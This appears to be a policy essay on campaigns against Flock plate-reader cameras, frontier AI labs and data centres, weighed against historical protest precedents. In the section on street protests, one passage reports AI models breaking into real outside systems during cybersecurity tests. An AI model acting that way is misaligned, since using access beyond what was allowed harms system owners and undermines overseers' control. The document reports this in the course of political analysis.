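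One camera shows only that a car passed one spot, but a search across thousands of cameras can reveal where the driver sleeps, worships and sees a doctor. When a city shares its data with other police departments, its residents also depend on the conduct of officers they have no say over. If each of 125 departments independently had a 1% chance of an officer misusing the data in a given year, the chance of misuse in at least one of them would be about 72%.

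Outside police departments ran some of the searches that alarmed residents. In 2025 a Texas sheriff's office tracked a woman after what the authorities called a self-administered abortion, although an officer wrote that the search was for her safety, according to the Massachusetts broadcaster CAI (2026). Outside departments also searched Denver's data, allegedly for the immigration agency ICE, according to search logs published by the ACLU of Colorado (SlashGear's *Cities Are Fighting Back Against The Law-Breaking Flock License Plate Cameras*). Flock had insisted that it had no federal contracts. In August 2025 it admitted running a pilot programme with two federal agencies, Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations, and paused it, according to the Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Responds to Flock Safety Pausing Federal Access* (2025). Data from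 a city's cameras could therefore be used for deportations even if the city had promised not to help with them.

### How many contracts ended

Secure Justice, the group that sued San Francisco over facial recognition, counted 214 cities and counties that dropped Flock between 2021 and the end of August 2026. Ninety did so in August 2026 alone, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). Secure Justice campaigns against the cameras, and its *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspended and lapsed contracts as well as terminated ones, so some of these places may turn their cameras back on.

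Three other counts are lower. ABC News' *Flock cameras trigger nationwide backlash over privacy concerns, police abuse* (2026) cites Politico's count, and Curl's *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (2026) cites the ACLU's. The Signal's *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras* (2026) reports the third, which comes from a database launched in August by the Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm that also opposes the cameras.

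| Count | What it covers | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | Plate readers of any make, cancelled or deactivated | January to early August 2026 | More than 50 |
| ACLU | Flock contracts ended | Year to July 2026 | More than 55 |
| Institute for Justice | Plate-reader contracts of any make, cancelled or not renewed | From January 2025 to about September 2026 | More than 100 |
| Secure Justice | Flock contracts ended, suspended or not renewed | 2021 to August 2026 | 214 |

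These counts are compatible, because the lower ones cover shorter periods and two of them stop before the August surge. The estimate of that surge's size is based on Secure Justice's figures. The total has certainly grown since then. In early October, *The Number Of Cities That Have Dropped Flock Camera Contracts* (Chemello, 2026) described a tenfold rise in the pace within a couple of months.

Most of Flock's customers have stayed. The company had contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies in February 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026), so 214 departures amount to about 4%. *Flock cameras, public safety and use of AI* (Marquez, 2026), an article from a consultancy, put the number of American organisations using the cameras in August at more than 7,000. Volunteers for the website DeFlock have mapped over 135,000 plate readers across the country, about four fifths of them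 made by Flock.

### San Diego

Around 2016, San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors. Its sustainability department promoted them as a way to monitor traffic and parking, but the police began using the video in 2018. In response, civil rights groups, immigrant organisations and technology experts formed the TRUST SD Coalition, and by late summer 2020 the whole system was off. This account is from *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA, a coalition member that works with immigrants and refugees.

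In 2023 the council approved a smaller but more powerful system, with 500 streetlight cameras linked to Flock's plate-reading software. It cost about $2 million a year, according to KOGO's *City Votes To Turn Off 500 Flock Cameras* (2026). The council backed the contract several more times, most recently around June 2026.

Opponents kept coming to council meetings. In late August a man dressed as Darth Vader told the members, "The Emperor is a fan of flock." In September the local ACLU foundation sued the city and its police department over the cameras. On 13 October Stephen Whitburn, a councilman who had repeatedly voted for the contract, changed sides. He said many people feared the cameras were helping President Trump's immigration crackdown, and families were afraid of being separated. *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority* (McWhinney, 2026) reported that his switch gave opponents a majority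 on the nine-member council.

Eight days later a council committee voted to end the contract. The full council still had to agree, and the mayor, Todd Gloria, could veto its decision (Bowen (2026), in *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock*). Gloria seemed likely to do so, because he had said that month that limiting plate readers amounted to "making life easier for criminals".

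On 12 November the broadcaster KPBS reported that police had used Flock to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. Councilman Raul Campillo, who had supported the cameras until then, demanded an immediate suspension and an audit. That gave opponents six votes, enough to override a veto, and the next day Gloria said he would not use his veto. The council president moved the yearly review under the surveillance oversight ordinance from December to 16 November, and the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to stop using the cameras. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a reposted KPBS report, describes these events.

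Opponents had a majority a month before the public knew about the tracking. Without that scandal, the council would probably still have voted against Flock, but perhaps only by five to four, and Gloria could have vetoed the decision. The scandal added a sixth vote, enough to override a veto. The yearly review also helped opponents, because it meant supporters could not put off a vote indefinitely. The coalition's influence on Whitburn is harder to judge, because immigration raids would have frightened many residents even without a campaign.

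By noon the next day, the only officers who still had access were two administrators who were closing the system down. Police kept images they had already saved as evidence, and the rest were due for deletion. This is a cancellation on the outcome scale. The 2020 shutdown was also a cancellation, but the council approved new cameras about three years after it.

### Renewals, vetoes and governors

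An expiring contract gives opponents a deadline and lets a city leave without breaking an agreement. Los Angeles police let their Flock contract expire in July 2026. An audit by the city's inspector general had found that in two months the department investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles Flock had wrongly flagged as stolen. The department's stated objection was to terms that gave Flock ownership of the data (Smalley, 2026, *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*).

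The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which had opposed the department's use of crime forecasting, wanted more than better contract terms. Its organiser Hamid Khan described Flock as "a road map for mass deportation", although the police said they had not used it to assist immigration enforcement (ABC7 Los Angeles' *Opponents and privacy advocates react after LAPD ends its contract* (2026)). The department was still negotiating with Flock in September, so the cameras may return. But the police commission now requires public input and a commission vote before any new plate-reader contract.

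In New Bedford, councillors had reportedly approved the cameras without realising it, through a vague line in the police budget. The cameras stopped operating in August 2026. That month, shouting at a council meeting led the council president to suspend it, delaying a vote on the cameras (Lennon, 2026, *Council meeting on Flock cameras erupts into chaos, delaying vote*). In October the city gave Flock notice that it would not renew the contract, which expired on 12 November (Bianchi, 2026, *New Bedford confirms it won’t renew Flock license-plate reader contract*).

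The mayor, Jon Mitchell, nevertheless vetoed the council's temporary ban and instead proposed rules for using plate readers. The council overrode him eight to three in late November, according to Focal News' *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras* (2026). The contract had already lapsed, so the override took away nothing the police were using. Its purpose was to limit what the city could do next.

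Providence, Rhode Island, had about 60 Flock cameras when its council voted nine to three on 3 December to ban all plate readers used for policing. Mayor Brett Smiley promised a veto, and supporters need ten votes to override it, one more than the ban received, according to News Radio 920's *Mayor Promises Veto Of Council Ban Of Automated Reading Cameras* (2026).

Two Republican governors acted without waiting for local councils. On 28 August Greg Abbott of Texas barred state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras. The Texas Tribune was about to report that one agency had secretly spent $30 million from a tax on car insurance on a network of them. Three days later Florida's transport department banned plate readers of every make from state highways. Its governor, Ron DeSantis, had just said that where people drive was "none of the government's damn business". Both measures are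 restrictions rather than complete bans, since Texas cities can still spend their own money on the cameras and Florida can keep them on local streets. But Smalley reports that El Paso and several Florida sheriffs then ended their contracts, so the governors' decisions had effects beyond what they required. A later governor could probably reverse either measure without a legislative vote.

Left-wing opponents mostly feared how particular agencies would use the data, for example to deport immigrants or enforce other states' abortion laws. Many conservatives and libertarians objected to the state recording innocent drivers at all. John Shirley, a constable in Hood County, Texas, covered the cameras after county commissioners voted to remove them, and wrote that "warrantless tracking doesn't belong in a free society". Like the ranchers and environmentalists who opposed the MX missile, the two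 sides could cooperate because they wanted the same equipment gone.

Their different reasons affect whether a compromise from a company or mayor will satisfy them. Keeping federal agents out of the data might satisfy someone worried about deportations, but it does not address Shirley's objection. In August 2026 Flock shortened its default storage period from 30 days to seven and added a mode for preserving data needed in an investigation. Both changes count as redesigns won by the campaign. Shorter storage partly addresses both groups' concerns, though the network remains in place.

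### What the police stand to lose

Police value the cameras because a plate number is often the best lead they have. If a witness remembers only a red pickup with a dented door, police can use Flock to search for one. Billy Grogan, a former police chief in Dunwoody, Georgia, credits the system with helping to solve hundreds of cases that might have gone unsolved. Sharing the data widely also has a legitimate use, because a murder suspect can cross a county line in minutes.

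Such accounts do not show how many crimes would have gone unsolved without the cameras, since detectives might have found the same car from a shop's video or a phone record. Breached.company, a security blog critical of Flock, calls the independent evidence thin and notes that most of the case studies come from vendors. In a randomised trial in northern Virginia, published in 2011, Cynthia Lum and colleagues found that putting plate readers in a few patrol cars did not measurably reduce crime. But the trial tested deterrence, with far fewer readers than police can draw on today, so it does not settle whether Flock helps investigations.

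The 161 false alerts in Los Angeles are also hard to interpret without the number of correct ones. The cancellations may provide better evidence. If Flock helps police solve many crimes, the share of car thefts and robberies they solve should fall in places that dropped it, compared with similar places that kept it.

### Replacement cameras

Axon and Motorola sell rival plate readers. One police agency replaced Flock with Axon after a year of controversy over ICE's access to its data, according to a list on the campaign website stopflock.pages.dev. Changing supplier may reduce outside access if the new system is kept local. Many companies sell such systems, according to ACLU guidance. But changing supplier does not help people who object to police recording their movements at all, so activists in several cities have also tried to prevent a switch to another brand (Liberation News' *Nationwide,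 communities say*).

Providence's ordinance was written to prevent this. It covers any camera, software or database that captures or searches plate information for police purposes, with exceptions for uses such as tolls and parking (Ahlquist, 2026, *Providence residents debate ALPRs at Council meeting*). This scope makes it much harder to avoid than a ban on one company's product.

Cancelling a contract does not always remove the cameras promptly. Flock owns the cameras it put up in Los Angeles. In 2025 Evanston, Illinois, ordered the company to take its cameras down, found that it had put some back up, and covered them. New Bedford's council asked for the city's cameras to be covered while they were suspended. A driver who leaves a city without Flock may also pass a neighbouring town's cameras within minutes.

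### Protest or scandal

The number of cancellations rose about fourfold between July and August 2026, which is too fast for local organising alone to explain. Several scandals broke in August. Savannah, Georgia, fired six police employees over alleged misuse of the cameras, and a Kentucky officer was arrested on suspicion of tracking an ex-girlfriend more than 2,000 times. Protests also increased that month, including a march to Flock's Boston offices and a demonstration by hundreds of people outside its conference in Atlanta. Vandals had damaged cameras in at least 36 states, but there is no good evidence on whether that helped or hurt the campaign.

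Some localities dropped Flock before these scandals. Scarsdale, a village in New York State, ended its contract in August 2025 after more than 400 residents signed a petition, according to King (2025). At least 30 localities had cancelled or deactivated their cameras by February 2026, including liberal college towns such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Eugene, Oregon. Fear of immigration enforcement was a major reason, so even these early decisions depended partly on federal policy. Some agencies also had practical reasons. One gave up Flock because disclosure requests overwhelmed its staff after a court ruled that the images were public records.

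Opponents also helped create the scandals by publicizing misuse. The ACLU of Colorado published Denver's search logs, and Common Dreams reported that the Institute for Justice had compiled more than 100 cases of police misuse. Without that work, a councillor in another state might have dismissed each case as one bad officer. The wave most likely happened because campaigners had already made the contracts controversial in many places, and the scandals then persuaded officials who had resisted the campaigners.

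## Campaigns against frontier AI companies and data centres, 2023 to 2026

Opponents of licence-plate cameras could ask a council to end a contract. Campaigners against frontier AI have few public decisions like that to contest, because a handful of companies train the strongest models with private money, and no American public body has to approve a training run. Some have therefore pressed the companies and national governments. Others, often with different motives, have gone to the local officials who approve data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models.

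### From two protesters to about a thousand

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a letter asking AI companies to stop training models stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but none of the leading companies paused. PauseAI, which started in the Netherlands that spring, holds street protests to demand an international halt to the training of the most powerful models until developers can show that they are safe. According to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), only two people came to its first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office.

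Stop AI, a smaller American group, wanted a permanent ban and used civil disobedience. Its members blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and police arrested several of them. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its offices there after a reported threat from a former member of the group. Stop AI said it had expelled him and remained committed to nonviolence.

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, one of Stop AI's founders, began a hunger strike of about 30 days outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. He wanted the company to stop trying to build ever more powerful AI. Two men also stopped eating outside Google DeepMind in London. They asked its head, Demis Hassabis, to promise to stop releasing frontier models if rival companies did the same. Neither company agreed. Hassabis supported a call for a slowdown a year later, but so did the heads of rival companies, and there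 is no evidence that the hunger strike influenced him.

That October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public supported building it. The signatories ranged from the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, but no government adopted the ban.

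The street protests grew in 2026. On 11 July hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, 2026). Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems four times during cybersecurity tests, and Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. In September an Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% (IBTimes UK, *'10% Chance of Extinction'*, 2026). Foot writes that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days.

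A researcher from Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had argued in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* that trigger events mostly strengthen movements that already exist. PauseAI's experience fits that argument, since it had campaigned for three years before its membership surged. But signing up online is much easier than attending a rally. On 17 September, two days after PauseAI demonstrated outside Downing Street, a "Stop the AI Race" rally at a technology conference in San Francisco drew about two dozen people (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

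Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched Irreplaceable in August to build a broader coalition. The group's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists a nurses' union, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement among its partners. On 20 October the group held walkouts in 50 American cities and on college campuses. The protesters wanted a freeze on AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules first. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office. There is no reliable national total, but 50 rallies of that size would have involved only about 1,200 people.

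PauseAI described its march in London on 21 November as its largest so far. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts the turnout at around 1,000, while Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported hundreds. *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Murden, 2026) reports that hundreds more joined a "March Against the Machines" in London two weeks later. In Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the organisers complained about misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage, and asked for democratic oversight rather than a pause.

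So far, these protests count as no change on the outcome scale, because nobody has shown that any of them made a company stop or slow the training of a stronger model.

### Data centres

Opponents of data centres have won much more. Data Center Watch, a research project that sells reports on political risk, counted at least 75 American projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March 2026 (*Q1 2026*, 2026). These projects were worth about $130 billion, roughly the same as the total for all of 2025. The number of active opposition groups more than doubled to 833, according to Stan's *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (2026). Data Center Watch counted another 45 blocked or delayed projects, worth $68 billion, from April to June, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

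Those totals combine cancelled projects with others that may still go ahead. The research firm Relae counted only cancellations and found 16 between July and September, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) values them at $64 billion. Local governments refused seven of the projects, zoning bans stopped four, and developers withdrew the other five. The 11 official decisions are good evidence that opponents influenced officials who could block the projects. The withdrawals are weaker evidence, because developers may also withdraw when they can't find enough electricity or a tenant.

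Many places have also declared moratoria, some before anyone had proposed a data centre there. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists pauses of six months in Harpersville, Alabama, and 18 months in Santa Fe County, New Mexico. Independence County, Arkansas, is refusing data centres through 2031 because its water supply is limited. Earlier in the year, Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. New York later began the first statewide moratorium, which stops new hyperscale (very large) data centres for a year. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott paused new connections to the electricity grid and ordered an audit of data-centre projects.

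Opponents of data centres won 40 of the 41 local ballot measures decided on 3 November. The figures below come from Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development*.

| Result | Number | Place on the outcome scale |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban approved | 5 | Restriction |
| Partial ban approved, for example on large data centres only | 12 | Restriction |
| Six-month moratorium approved | 3 | Delay |
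| New zoning, voter-approval or financial rules approved | 5 | Restriction |
| Rezoning or other permission rejected | 6 | Cancellation or relocation of particular projects |
| Non-binding vote against data centres | 9 | No change |
| Proposed limit rejected | 1 | No change |

Opponents had also won all six of the year's earlier local votes. The 98% figure can't be generalised to all towns, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where people are already angry. But opposition is common elsewhere too. In an October poll in Ohio, which had 21 of the 41 measures, 71% favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

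It is much less clear that opponents have reduced total construction. Developers often consider more sites than they need, so a company that wants ten data centres and applies for 15 can lose five applications and still build all ten. Some towns expect refused projects to move. Superior, Wisconsin, passed its moratorium after Google proposed a data centre in a neighbouring town across the Minnesota border. Spending has also continued to grow. According to figures Fortune published in October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025.

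Developers find it harder to move their projects as more places refuse data centres. After the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short moratoria could affect about 45% of planned American capacity, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026). Delays on that scale could slow the training of stronger models, which needs a great deal of computing power, but companies could prioritise training on the computers they have or build abroad. Elon Musk remarked that data centres in space were "looking pretty appealing right now". Developers are also challenging their opponents and have begun to win, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*.

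Protest probably explains many of the local refusals, because councils had often welcomed the tax revenue before residents organised. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, credits Black environmental campaigners with years of work on the issue. President Trump has called the opposition a "China PR thing", but experts told PolitiFact that was an exaggeration. Rising electricity bills are a better alternative explanation for the refusals, since they would have annoyed voters even without a campaign.

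Most residents object to power costs, water use, noise or the loss of land. A developer can address some of these objections by paying for its own power plant or choosing a remote site, neither of which would slow AI development. Groups such as Irreplaceable want to unite these residents with people who fear AI itself. One sign outside OpenAI in October read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". The alliance may not last if a developer offers residents enough to drop their objections.

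### Products and reporting duties

Strikes have had more effect than marches on how companies use AI. In 2023 Hollywood's writers stopped work for nearly five months and its actors for nearly four, partly over AI. The writers' new contract prevents studios from requiring them to use AI, and the actors won rules on consent and pay for digital copies of themselves. The unions could win these restrictions because studios needed their members' work, whereas a company training a model does not need anything from the people protesting outside its office.

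California and New York have passed laws that apply directly to frontier AI developers. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required safety measures and made developers liable for some disasters. In September 2025 he signed a milder bill, SB 53. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These companies must publish their plans for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and generally have 15 days to report serious safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

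New York's legislature went further in June 2025 with the original version of its RAISE Act, which would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to drop this prohibition and follow California's approach more closely. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, and the main duties begin in 2027.

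Both laws restrict companies by regulating what they disclose. Neither requires permission to train a model, and even the clause that New York dropped covered release rather than training. Street protest seems to have played a small part. Advocacy groups lobbied for the bills, an expert panel that Newsom had appointed recommended more transparency, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Industry lobbying helps explain why both states settled for weaker rules.

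The laws might not exist if Congress had barred states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, after objections from governors, state attorneys general and children's advocates. It is uncertain how long the laws will last. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects differing state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard.

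### Pressure from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Appealing to the government rather than just to their employers makes sense, because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a rival.

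Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown that September, and Hassabis, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed a law for the leading companies. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. The government could also block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes the general pause that PauseAI wants.

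According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Trump adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", which means a regulated industry shaping the rules for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new competitor, and a leading company may benefit from rules that slow its rivals. But the waiting period would hold back the leaders most, since they have the strongest models. Even if Amodei is acting out of self-interest, the plan could still reduce a real risk. Congress could reduce large companies' advantage by applying the rules only above a high threshold of computing power and by having people independent of the industry write the tests.

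The employees' letter appeared two days before Anthropic's first disclosure, so the disclosures did not prompt it, although some signatories may already have known about the incidents. Amodei's September call followed the letter, the disclosures and several weeks of public alarm, and their effects are hard to separate. The small crowds outside the companies' offices are the least likely explanation for his call. Congress has not passed any of the proposals, so for now the result is no change.

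### Polls and the midterm elections

In October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Protest cannot have created most of this concern, because 72% of American voters already wanted to slow AI down in a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, when protests drew a handful of people. Campaigners have been more successful at giving politicians specific demands to support, especially on data centres.

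Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won Ohio's Senate race, had called his opponent "the face of data centers". The Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters supported limits on AI and that her party should not wait until 2028 to deliver them. Hashim thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Data Center Watch had also found little evidence that a candidate's position on data centres consistently decides elections.

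Campaign money also makes the election results harder to interpret. Leading the Future, a fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, spent heavily against candidates who wanted strict AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First. The industry's campaign groups did poorly and those favouring safety rules did well, according to Hashim, but the election was so lopsided that it is difficult to tell how much their money mattered.

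The new Congress takes office in January 2027. Hashim thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely, and some leading House Democrats want a national moratorium on new data centres. In *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, Revell (2026) notes that analysts expect AI investment to remain strong in 2027 and that Trump can still veto any bill. The day after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with as many as 56 senators and 261 representatives. Even with that many, they would need 11 more votes in the Senate and 29 more in the House to override a veto.

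## How far the earlier cases apply to frontier AI

Some people doubt that a law passed by Congress could slow frontier AI for long. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI business, made the best-known case for this view in the book *The Coming Wave* (2023). Harrison wrote *Efficacy of AI Activism* partly as a reply.

### Suleyman and Harrison on precedent

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or printing, is used across the whole economy and leads to further inventions. Suleyman counts AI as one and holds that for such technologies "proliferation is the default". The Ottoman Empire did without a printing press until 1727, Japan shut out most of the world for almost 300 years, and imperial China refused British manufactures, but all three eventually accepted what they had kept out. In an excerpt from the book, *From the Page* (2025), Suleyman adds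 that inventors quickly lose control of their inventions. Gutenberg only wanted to make money printing Bibles, but his press helped cause the Reformation.

Harrison accepts that very useful technologies probably spread in the end, but asks how long that takes. The Ottomans held out against printing for more than 250 years after Gutenberg, while the rest of Europe went on printing. A country willing to fall behind can often keep a technology out, but people who fear a worldwide catastrophe from AI need every capable country to hold back.

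Even a short delay could be valuable if people used the time well. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Its researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Harrison overstated the disagreement by writing that Suleyman's proposals did not include slowing AI down. Suleyman's ten proposals include treaties, popular movements, and export controls to buy time. In *AI's Wave*, a review of Suleyman's book, Mitcham and Fuchs point out that one chapter is called "Containment Is Not Possible" and a later one "Containment Must Be Possible". In November 2025 Suleyman said that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission" (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*). He has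 also said that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might "run away from us" (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*).

Harrison's more important objection is that electricity and printing are the wrong comparisons. Individual inventors developed many of the older technologies, but a handful of very large companies build frontier AI, amid rivalry between the United States and China. Most PauseAI supporters fear a future catastrophe, as opponents of nuclear weapons did. Few are trying to protect their own jobs, which was the Luddites' aim. Harrison therefore looks for technologies that resemble frontier AI in their developers, their commercial and strategic value, and their opponents' fears.

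Each comparison is useful for a different stage of the technology. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. Few organisations can train one, so Harrison's comparison fits the stage when companies are building stronger models. Suleyman's comparison fits better once a company has released a model for anyone to copy, because the model can then spread much as printing did.

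### Harrison's estimates

Harrison spent a few hours on each case and estimated how much protest had raised the chance of the outcome.

| Outcome | Estimated effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Britain adopts specific cuts in greenhouse gas emissions in 2019 | 40 to 70 |
| Harvard researchers drop SCoPEx, an experiment related to cooling the Earth with reflective particles | 30 to 60 |
| European governments stop approving new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s | 30 to 50 |
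| President Reagan turns towards the nuclear freeze | 20 to 40 |
| The superpowers sign the nuclear treaties that followed | 5 to 15 |
| British researchers cancel SPICE, another experiment of the same kind | 10 to 30 |
| Germany phases out nuclear power between 2011 and 2023 | 10 to 30 |
| Countries ban CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in the late 1970s | 5 to 25 |
| Governments tighten the international treaty on CFCs from 1990 | 1 to 10 |
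| Kazakhstan gives up its nuclear weapons | 5 to 15 |
| Sweden gives up its plans for a bomb | 1 to 15 |

The two cooling experiments show how Harrison arrived at these figures. Harvard's advisers put SCoPEx on hold about a month after Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, an indigenous organisation, demanded its cancellation. SPICE also faced a protest letter, but several of its engineers had applied for a patent, and the lead scientist gave that conflict of interest as the reason for cancelling. Harrison therefore gives protest less credit for SPICE's cancellation. That is sensible, but it is a judgement based mainly on timing and on what the people involved said.

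The choice of cases is a bigger weakness than the short research time. Harrison looked for technologies that had attracted protest and been restrained, so the sample can't show how often protest fails. Harrison also left out an American supersonic airliner that lost its government funding in 1971, reasoning that technical problems and rising costs may have mattered more than the protests. Omitting cases like that makes protest look more effective. Harrison discloses having joined several AI protests.

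For both the freeze and CFCs, Harrison's estimates are lower for international agreements than for domestic decisions. This is plausible because a treaty needs the consent of governments that the protesters cannot reach. The pattern is discouraging for a campaign that wants an international halt, but the estimates are all one person's guesses, so it may only reflect what Harrison already believed.

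Harrison studied genetically modified crops much more thoroughly, spending 70 to 80 hours on the history and surveying six historians. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to the crops rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Two of the trigger events, mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, did not involve the crops. Protesters destroyed trial fields, supermarkets removed genetically modified ingredients from their products, and by 1999 Europe had in effect stopped approving new crops. The protesters won even though the industry was rich and nobody had shown that the crops had caused a disaster.

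Conditions in Europe favoured opponents of modified crops. Green parties sat in several governments, each country could obstruct approvals, and shoppers lost little by buying unmodified food. American farmers kept planting modified crops on more than 70 million hectares. If protest against AI had a similar result, Europe would refuse some models while American and Chinese companies trained stronger ones. Harrison concluded in 2023 that protest was unlikely to bring about a pause soon, mainly because the protesters lacked political allies.

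### How AI differs

Most of the weapons in the earlier cases needed public money, so a legislature could stop them by withholding it. Private investors pay for most frontier AI, and they expect enormous returns. Harrison notes that DuPont, a large maker of CFCs, supported an international treaty partly because it could sell the substitutes. AI companies have no obvious substitute for frontier models. In 2023 Harrison put OpenAI's value at around $30 billion and Anthropic's at about $5 billion, and the industry has grown hugely since then. Governments do sometimes act against large financial interests. Germany closed its nuclear power stations even though a 2010 law had offered their owners around €73 billion in extra profits. But the German government had authority over all the power stations it wanted to close, and no government has authority over every AI company.

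Some AI developers are asking for a slowdown, though Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has resisted the idea, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Holmes reports in *Is Anthropic Making Claude Too Human to Control?* that Microsoft's leaders made calls similar to those of Anthropic's Dario Amodei. As with nuclear weapons, a split among elites may give campaigners more opportunity than they had in 2023. But OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that pacing does not mean stopping and that progress will remain rapid.

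The rivalry between the United States and China makes nuclear weapons a closer precedent than crops or cameras. Most Americans wanted a nuclear freeze only if the Soviet Union froze its weapons too, and they would probably set the same condition for China. One expert thinks slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War treaties, according to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Barnett sees one advantage today, which is that the two countries dominate both AI and world politics and so could make an agreement and bring in their allies.

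AI is also far more useful to ordinary people than a missile. In the Oxford thesis *Public Opinion and National Security*, Singer (2024) argues that people gain a personal stake in security policy when it affects technology they use every day. Young TikTok users, for example, can vote against politicians who want to ban the app. A limit on training AI models would be easier to defend than a ban on using them, because people could keep the models they already have.

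Fallout contaminated children's milk, whereas the worst harms that campaigners expect from AI have not happened. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a randomised trial by the research group Social Change Lab, which measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. Human extinction was the least motivating, scoring 14 out of 100. The trial measured stated willingness rather than action, but the result is consistent with the small crowds outside AI companies and the larger opposition to data centres.

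Finally, campaigners can use many local vetoes but few that would stop AI development as a whole. Suppliers of the most advanced chipmaking machines and memory come closest to providing one. There are only a handful of them, so the governments of the places where those companies operate have influence similar to that of the countries that hosted American missiles. But those governments also profit from the industry. Singer found that people in Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips, were more willing to make sacrifices to keep a technological advantage when an adversary was competing for it.

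### Why restraint may become harder

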